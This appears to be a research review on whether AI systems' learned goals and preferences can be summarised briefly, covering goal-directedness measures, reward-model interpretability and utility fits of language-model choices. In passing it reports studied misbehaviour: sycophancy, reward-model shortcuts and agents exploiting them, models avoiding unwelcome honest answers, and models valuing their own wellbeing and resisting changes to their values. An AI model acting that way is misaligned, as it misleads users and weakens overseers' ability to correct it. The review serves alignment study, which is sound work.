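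Other methods don't require researchers to choose a proposition in advance, but they mostly find concepts. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that the feature could reflect a habit of flattering people rather than a goal of flattering them. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals, but it may be inaccurate and leave out important goals.

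He thinks eliminativists may be right that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers to refine them. But he doubts that anyone will explain AI systems well without some notion of goals and of models of the world. His own notion of a goal is broad enough to include a thermostat, which aims at a certain temperature. This avoids arguments about whether machines have minds, but it also means a system needs very little to have a goal.

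### Do language models have intentions?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him because the original did. They argue that even an entirely new sentence from a language model can inherit its meaning from human writing in a similar way.

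Invented names are harder to explain. When asked to describe a real historical figure under a made-up name, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. Assuming this intention would also help predict the model's answers to further questions about Marion Starlight.

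According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is considerably simpler than its rivals and accurate enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as citing gravity, but it leads to worse predictions about other cases. A person's desire for coffee explains why they bought some far more simply than cell biology does, without losing much accuracy.

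They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions. They don't claim to have proved this, because interpretationism is controversial and the reference might come from people, for instance from how readers understand the name. The example is only weak evidence about learned objectives, since the intention came from a user's request and might not outlast the conversation.

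The requirement about other circumstances helps us interpret the coin agent. Its goal may be to go right, or it may be to reach the coin, which the agent fails to recognise away from the wall. If the agent would still go right with better vision, the second interpretation is a bad one, even if nobody ever improves its vision.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They start with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. For every level of success that an agent pursuing U could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of model policies, Π_U, which range from incompetent to perfect. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better the best of these predicts the actual policy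 π than random guessing does:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | information at D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here D stands for each decision, n_D is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policies go towards the cheese with probability

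e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, which also gives 80%. The average log-probability of its choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. So does one that always avoids it, because the measure counts pursuing the opposite of U as equally goal-directed.

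Dividing the score by ln 2 converts it to bits. The 80% mouse scores 0.28, so knowing its goal saves 0.28 bits per choice. At 10 bits a word, "it wants the cheese" takes 40 bits, so including it starts to shorten the record after about 144 choices. The measure avoids much of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because it assumes how an agent with a given goal would behave.

If nobody knows the goal, an algorithm can search for the utility function that best predicts the policy. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on agents that had to reach a goal area in a grid of 40 squares without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the agents' scores for the true reward fell, because doing well had become easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. The scores for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest part of the goal area,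 so a function that valued only those squares predicted their behavior better than the true reward did.

A high score doesn't mean anyone can say what the goal is. In this experiment, the fitted utility function was itself a small neural network. With only 40 squares, a person could print its value for each one and perhaps notice that the high values were all in one corner. For a language model, the utility function might need billions of weights, and even if it fit very well, it would be a second network that nobody can describe.

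The measure can also give high scores too easily. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward its exact actions, as the bottle cap's does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Researchers could address the problem by allowing only utility functions over outcomes, or by penalising complicated ones. The penalty would bring the measure closer to description length. Neither remedy guarantees that the goal will still predict behaviour in new situations. The score applies only to the situations in which researchers measured it, and calculating it for large systems may be impractical.

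### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind is objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples seem answerable. They imagine a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so nobody could tell whether it was trying to get there. The formula would give this mouse a score of 0. That seems right if the score measures evidence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because the mouse's choices give no evidence either way.

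Other agents pose a harder problem. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be making similar judgements about it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when agents respond to each other. Assistants constantly respond to people, so a measure that treats their surroundings as passive may fit them badly.

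Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Adding a condition to any goal produces a slightly different goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both. They think that methods that examine a system's internals have the same problem.

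So people have to choose which distinctions to measure, but the mouse's behaviour then determines the score. Like the diner who ordered beans, the mouse may have no preference as exact as the sentence suggests. Many of the distinctions will make no difference to a reader's predictions, but others could matter a great deal. An assistant that "wants to help the user" might aim to get the user's task done, to leave the user satisfied, or to earn a high rating. An auditor could tell these aims apart by testing the assistant with users who give high ratings to bad work, and the description would need a few more words for each distinction that changed what the assistant did.

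## Can a reward model's preferences be reduced to a few written principles?

A reward model's preferences are easier to study than the goals of a mouse or a maze agent, which observers have to infer from behavior and which are hard to separate from the agent's or animal's abilities. A reward model outputs a single number, so researchers can give it any response, change a few words, and see how the score changes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems. If short descriptions work for any learned objectives, they should work for those of reward models.

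The difference between the scores of two responses gives the probability that a person would choose one over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training reduces −log P for the choices people actually made, which is also the length of a record of those choices for someone who has the model. A reward model is therefore already a description of human choices, but stating it takes billions of bits and none of it is in words.

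A written summary could try to describe either the human choices or the reward model trained on them. These are different tasks, because the reward model may miss some patterns in the choices and learn preferences that aren't in them. Neither summary would be enough to establish what an assistant trained with the reward model pursues, because training doesn't copy the reward model's scoring into the assistant.

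### From choices to principles

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, and developers train on its judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They start with the choices and look for the list of principles, c, from which a language model M best reconstructs them:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

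Here p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that M makes when it follows c, and n for the maximum number of principles, usually five. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match.

Their algorithm first shows a language model one pair at a time, together with the human choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of the proposals are nearly identical, so the algorithm clusters them by meaning and samples one at random from each cluster. A language model then tests each remaining principle on every pair, voting for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that get more incorrect votes than correct ones or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Of the rest, it keeps the n principles with the largest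 surplus of correct votes.

Testing and filtering the principles mattered most, because a principle that plausibly explains one choice often fails on others. When the researchers drew principles at random instead, agreement on one set of choices fell from 66% to 41%.

The table shows how often a language model matched the original choices with and without the generated principles. Without them, it picked the response it considered better. The researchers created the first three sets of choices from simple rules. AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM contain people's choices between chatbot responses. "Reversed" means the researchers swapped every choice.

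| Choices to reconstruct | Model reading the principles | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |
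| One Chatbot Arena user | GPT-4o | 83% | 93% |
| Another Chatbot Arena user | GPT-4o | 89% | 94% |
| PRISM, people born in one region | GPT-4o | 58% | 77% |

The arbitrary tastes are the clearest evidence that a few principles can carry information, because the model had no other basis for predicting that someone would prefer cats to dogs. The evidence from individual users is much weaker. The two users made only 9 and 12 choices, so each improvement amounts to about one choice or less, and the researchers tested the principles on the same choices they had used to produce them.

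The PRISM result has the same weakness, since it is based on 30 choices. Recording them takes 30 bits, the length of three words at the rate used earlier, so no sentence could compress them much. If a single ten-word principle had produced the whole improvement from 58% to 77%, it would save about 0.2 bits per choice and would have to hold for nearly 500 choices to shorten the record.

### How much the reader supplies

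The generated principles made GPT-4o worse at predicting the original AlpacaEval choices. Findeis and colleagues think it probably relied on the short list and left out subtler considerations that it would otherwise have used. GPT-4o had already learned a good deal from its training about what people like in an answer, and a few sentences were a poor substitute for that.

Agreement depends on both the principles and the model that reads them, which is why M appears in the formula. With the same principles for the reversed AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o reached 66% agreement and GPT-3.5-Turbo only 39%. Two of Anthropic's Claude models could also use a list that GPT-4o wrote, though not as well as GPT-4o. This suggests that the principles express concepts that several models, and perhaps people, share.

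Reversing all of GPT-4o's own judgements would have matched 72% of the reversed choices, more than the generated principles did. "Choose the worse answer" might therefore have worked about as well as the whole list. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the list had a similar effect, because a few principles that oppose the model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses its judgements even on pairs that no principle covers. In that case the list mostly points to preferences the model already has and describes little of their content.

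Different lists can also fit the same choices. The algorithm produced principles favouring wordy or redundant answers in three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval data, but one list included a principle favouring concise answers. Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them.

They also tested single principles on about 13,000 choices. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the Chatbot Arena pairs but matched only 57% of those choices. A preference for numbered lists matched 72% of the PRISM choices it applied to, but it applied to only 18% of pairs. The researchers chose these principles as possible biases, so others may predict preferences better. Still, if few principles are both broad and accurate, human preferences are heavy-tailed in the way that Lillicrap and Kording described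 for Go, and no short list will capture most of them.

### Features that predict people's choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the differences between paired responses. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on the differences. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

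A language model describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs where a feature is strongly active, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's actual values. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for differences in length.

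The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* similarly reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets.

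These results somewhat overstate how well words can describe preferences, because the regression uses the features' numerical values. A reader can't tell from the phrase "uses emojis" how much more strongly the feature responds to ten emojis than to two. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. For those, "people prefer the correct answer" might be a good summary, but a reader would have to solve the problem to use it.

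Adding more features barely improved the predictions, and most of the added features were redundant, so a longer list of the same kind probably wouldn't close the gap. Some evidence suggests that the features reflect people's reasons for their choices. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

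A good summary of one dataset can be wrong about another. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while the HH-RLHF annotators disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets. A summary of the mixture could list the conflicting preferences, but it wouldn't predict how a reward model trained on the mixture would weigh them.

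### The same choices, different networks

Developers normally build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that some of the reward model's values come from that earlier training. The researchers trained reward models from two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still had different value biases, which the researchers traced to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words. Even a perfect summary of the human choices in the preference data would therefore leave out some of the reward model's preferences.

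Christian and colleagues found large differences between ten leading open reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer. One model put "LOVE" first and also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-scoring answers were mainly slurs and words about violence, while the second's were mainly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples.

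Most of the models favoured common words, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, and some answers, including "sonder", scored well as both. A natural summary of these rankings, "It gives high scores to good things", would miss both patterns.

The researchers then had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that over 12,000 internet users had also compared. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, and one put "Sports bra" first. On average, two models put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.55), while a model and the public agreed on about 65% (a correlation of 0.29).

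One-word answers are unlike most responses in a reward model's training data, so a description could miss all these oddities and still predict scores for ordinary answers. But training another network to maximise the scores can push it towards unusual responses, as happened to the agent in the Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduced. A description that covers only ordinary answers would be least reliable in that situation.

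### Testing an explanation by editing the answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations directly on the reward model. The researchers train a language model, the explainer, to compare two responses and name specific behaviours that might account for the higher score. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers use the results to train the explainer to produce more explanations that pass.

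For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gave higher scores to responses that answered the question before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. When the editing model moved the direct answer in a better response to the end of the explanation, the response's score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

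The researchers tried this on three reward models. Depending on the reward model, 41% to 48% of the explanations from its best explainer passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If the edits had moved the scores up or down at random, about 25% would have passed. The explanations therefore identify some real causes of the scores, but more than half failed at least one test. Bad editing probably accounts for only a few of the failures, because two language models gave a sample of the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10, although one of them had made the edits.

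The tests are also fairly lenient. They check only whether the score moves in the right direction, so a pass doesn't show how much the behaviour matters. Another explanation passed even though removing the behaviour lowered the score only from 4.6 to 4.3.

In another test, a language model read a single explanation and picked the response that fitted it better. With explanations from the fully trained explainers, it picked the higher-scoring response 82% to 92% of the time. But the explainer wrote each explanation with the higher-scoring response already identified, so these figures don't show that anyone could have predicted the score.

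To describe the reward model RM-Mistral-7B as a whole, He and colleagues generated explanations for 100 pairs it had scored and combined them into 15 general preferences. The list is short, at just over 300 words or about 3,000 bits. It includes a preference for direct answers with little digression and another for answers that expand into wider background. Both may be real, but the list gives no weights and no rule for when each one applies.

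He and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a higher score without giving a better answer. They considered cases where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with the human choice and kept explanations that passed both tests. They found six shortcuts:

- padding the answer with repetition;
- using more polished or technical language;
- restating details from the user's message;
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about;
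- sounding more decisive;
- giving precise figures for uncertainty.

These can be compressed further, into 14 words: "It rewards signs of effort and expertise even when the answer is no better." A reader who knows how people try to impress an examiner could guess most of the list from that sentence.

The researchers then inserted the shortcuts into responses that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such shortcuts rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so naming the shortcuts contributed only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. For one of the other reward models, accuracy improved by only about 1 point in total.

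### Building a reward model around words

Instead of describing a finished network, engineers can build one that calculates its scores from concepts with names. In the concept bottleneck model of Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, the reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y).

Each c is a score for one of ten concepts, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. The weights w depend on the prompt, so safety can count more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. Anyone can look up which concepts produced a particular score.

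Neural networks still compute the concept scores, though, and "helpfulness" means whatever the network learned from GPT-4o's judgements of helpfulness. Laguna and colleagues found that a better way of selecting training labels made the concept scores more accurate but hardly changed the accuracy of the final preferences. A model can therefore predict choices about as well even when its concept scores match their names less closely. The experiment compared ways of selecting labels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a bottleneck loses compared with an ordinary reward model.

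An earlier model, ArmoRM, also combines scores for named qualities. When Christian and colleagues tested it as one of ten models, its choice for the greatest thing ever was "Gödel, Escher, Bach", the title of a book. Someone who had read the names of those qualities would be unlikely to have predicted this choice.

Other designs use features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the network's activations. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o wrote labels for these features. Feature 60,427, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Ten-word labels for 60,000 features would take about 6 million bits, far more than Claude's constitution. *SparseRM* (2025) selects only the most important features. Of the top ten for judging truthfulness, four concern whether a statement is correct, with labels such as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

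Named features can also improve accuracy when they supplement a network. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave text-based reward models four extra measurements: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each measurement had a weak effect alone, and much of their influence came from interactions. A written account of the model would have to explain those interactions as well as name the measurements.

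*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that takes a principle written in ordinary language, reasons about the responses, and scores them by that principle. The researchers tested it on RM-Bench, which includes pairs of answers where the correct one is plain and the wrong one is impressive, and told it to put factual accuracy ahead of length and style. It chose correctly 86.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the best conventional reward model they tested. Stating the principle in words did not reduce accuracy here, although some of the advantage probably came from reasoning before scoring.

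The researchers also tested the model on 50 principles that were not in its training data. It ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for a version trained and tested without principles. Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing didn't depend on reading the principle. Four language models supplied the correct rankings and people checked them, so the test partly measures agreement with how those models applied the principles.

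"Prefer the factually correct answer" is a short and largely accurate description of what this reward model does on RM-Bench. But the model uses about 8 billion weights to identify the correct answer. A person using this description could predict the model's scores on an easy history question, but would have to solve a hard mathematics problem before predicting the scores for its answers.

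## Do a language model's choices fit one consistent set of preferences?

A reward model gives every response a score, so its preferences between answers to the same prompt always form one ordering. A chatbot produces text instead of scores, and its preferences may not form one. For example, it might prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. Researchers can look for such cycles by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes. If cycles are rare, a utility function of the kind used in the maximum-entropy measure can summarise the choices by giving each outcome a number.

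### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

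P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it is 84%.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Cycles also became rarer with scale and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had left out of the fit.

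Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute mainly to overlapping training data. These models were also more opposed to future changes in their values.

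### From a table to a sentence

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so recording one choice for each pair takes 124,750 bits. If the choices are perfectly consistent, a ranking of the outcomes determines all of them, and recording that ranking takes log₂(500!) bits, or about 3,770. At the 94.4% accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found, correcting the errors would add about 38,800 bits, bringing the total to only about a third of the full record.

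But a ranking of 500 outcomes is not a verbal description, because a reader can't tell from it where a 501st outcome would go. A sentence describing a pattern in the ranking would let the reader work that out, but there might be no pattern. At 10 bits a word, there are at most 2^200 20-word sentences, compared with about 2^3,770 possible rankings. Almost all perfectly consistent rankings therefore have no short description.

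Real models' rankings are not random, so a few factors might explain much of them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for such factors by making 20 models choose between two questions and answer the one they chose. They labelled the questions with 15 features and estimated each feature's effect in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. A question with a lead of d points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of being chosen. The table converts four of the effects into chances, assuming that the two questions are otherwise alike.

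| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance that a model chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer has a high risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless, so a reader could have guessed the direction of the first two effects. The avoidance of unwelcome truths is more informative. These figures don't show what share of the choices all the features together would predict. The labels also depend on who applies them. The 20 models agreed only moderately about which features a question had, and Wang and colleagues used each model's own labels to estimate its preferences. A person with a different idea of an unwelcome truth would predict a model's choices less accurately from the same sentence.

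The models had an even stronger preference for questions based on their own free writing. The researchers let models write about anything, then wrote questions that would call for similar text. This preference can be described briefly as "it prefers questions that let it write what it would write anyway", but using that description requires samples of the model's free writing.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, tested 29 features on choices with no right answer, between numbers, baby names or invented city names. The rule "it picks the larger number" was correct for 70% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model. If stating this rule takes 50 bits, it starts to shorten the record of a model's choices after roughly 190 to 420 of them. All five models also tended to prefer names that start with a vowel. Other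 preferences were harder to list in advance. When a model generated the city names, it produced runs of related ones, such as names based on seasons, and under many prompts it then favoured some of these groups over others.

### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 of the countries from the earlier study. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when given a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

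Mazeika and colleagues had already argued that models can express indifference in a forced choice by always giving the same letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which was listed first, though it always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

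This doesn't fully answer Khan and colleagues, because GPT-4o's forced choices still favored some countries over others when they presented each pair in both orders. GPT-4o may have had weak preferences that it expressed only without a neutral option. It may also have learned that equal treatment is the acceptable answer, since Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny unequal preferences if asked directly. The two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. But the ten-to-one figure would have wrongly predicted every one of GPT-4o's answers on the five-point scale.

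The evidence on how much wording affects models' choices is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and found much less stability. Reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the text of an answer, often changed the models' responses by more than human responses typically differ between countries. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices. Blumer and colleagues used 50 paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and found that the wording could strengthen or weaken a feature's influence,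 usually for no obvious reason.

These results may be compatible. A list of 500 outcomes contains many easy comparisons, and a model will probably prefer a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact however the question is worded. These easy comparisons can keep the overall correlation high even when rewording changes the model's choices in closer ones. A description of the model's preferences among names would then have to specify the question, even though a description of its broad priorities could hold when the question is reworded.

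Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function can easily fit a fixed list of choices without fitting new ones. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, models did so across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, and the best model did so in 80.1%.

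The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. If the six steps between versions were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean about 92% of the steps went the right way. A statistical model that used the version's position also predicted unseen choices well. So "It prefers more of a good thing" would describe these models fairly accurately, even though their preferences are not fully consistent.

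Consistency did not rise steadily with scale in this experiment. With reasoning turned off, the medium-sized version of GPT-5.4 passed 54.1% of the time and the largest 41.3%. All three sizes did better with reasoning turned on. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer cycles in more capable models. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

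### Choices and effort

Even an accurate table of a model's choices may fail to predict its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entries 76.8% of the time.

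The models could therefore write better, but they didn't do so when offered an outcome they preferred. The utilities closely matched the models' forced choices but had almost no relation to their effort. Calling the outcome with the highest utility the model's goal would wrongly lead readers to expect the model to work harder for it.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The studies so far compare a model's choices with one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead ask why models fail at tasks that have a correct answer. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same errors repeatedly, while a "hot mess" should make different errors each time. The researchers ask a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

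error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, with both summed over all questions.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If a model picks A 40% of the time and each other option 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Using squared error, one of the versions the researchers tried, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The variance is 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72. Error-incoherence is 0.72/(0.48 + 0.72) = 0.6.

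| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, because it has almost no consistent error. A high value therefore doesn't mean a model is unreliable overall.

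Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have surpassed. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and multiple-choice questions about safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors varied more.

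The researchers studied the effect of model size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

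Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, called *ensembling*, divided the variance by the number of answers averaged and left bias unchanged. In the example with a variance of 0.72, averaging eight answers would cut the variance to 0.09 and error-incoherence to about 0.16. An agent can't average over several attempts in the same way once it has sent an email or deleted a file. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts.

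The researchers conclude that advanced systems working on difficult tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what the developers wanted. They expect most errors to be consistent when the objective is badly specified, as it was for the agents that exploited a reward model's mistakes. Their results are therefore weak evidence against reward-seeking.

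### What counts as coherent?

Critics argue that this line of research combines different notions of coherence. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which people ranked AI models, other living things, well-known humans and organisations. One group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that another group ranked as more intelligent. The survey explained coherence partly as behaviour that fits a single fixed utility function or a self-consistent set of goals, and partly as not undermining oneself. By the first standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google, but Google may have more goals without its parts working against each other.

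A person who takes up acrobatics similarly becomes more capable and harder to sum up, but not necessarily more self-defeating. Critics add that a highly capable system could be dangerous even if it wasted much of its effort on conflicting aims. One reply is that at least one kind of coherence should increase, because developers want systems that can complete long tasks, and such tasks require keeping to a plan.

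Error-incoherence measures only whether repeated attempts at one question go wrong in the same way. A model could answer each question the same way every time and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It could also rank outcomes stably but make scattered mistakes in difficult calculations. Neither the utility fits nor the error measurements show whether one goal produces the behaviour, or whether anyone could state that goal briefly.

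### Erratic choices with a short description

A model that answers four-option questions at random is erratic, but four words describe it: "it picks at random." That description gives the right probabilities, although recording each answer still takes 2 bits. Another model might give a wrong answer to each of 1,000 four-option questions and repeat it every time that question is asked, with no pattern in which wrong option it picks. Its error-incoherence would be zero, but listing its answers would take about 1,585 bits even for a reader who knows the correct ones, and no summary would be shorter.

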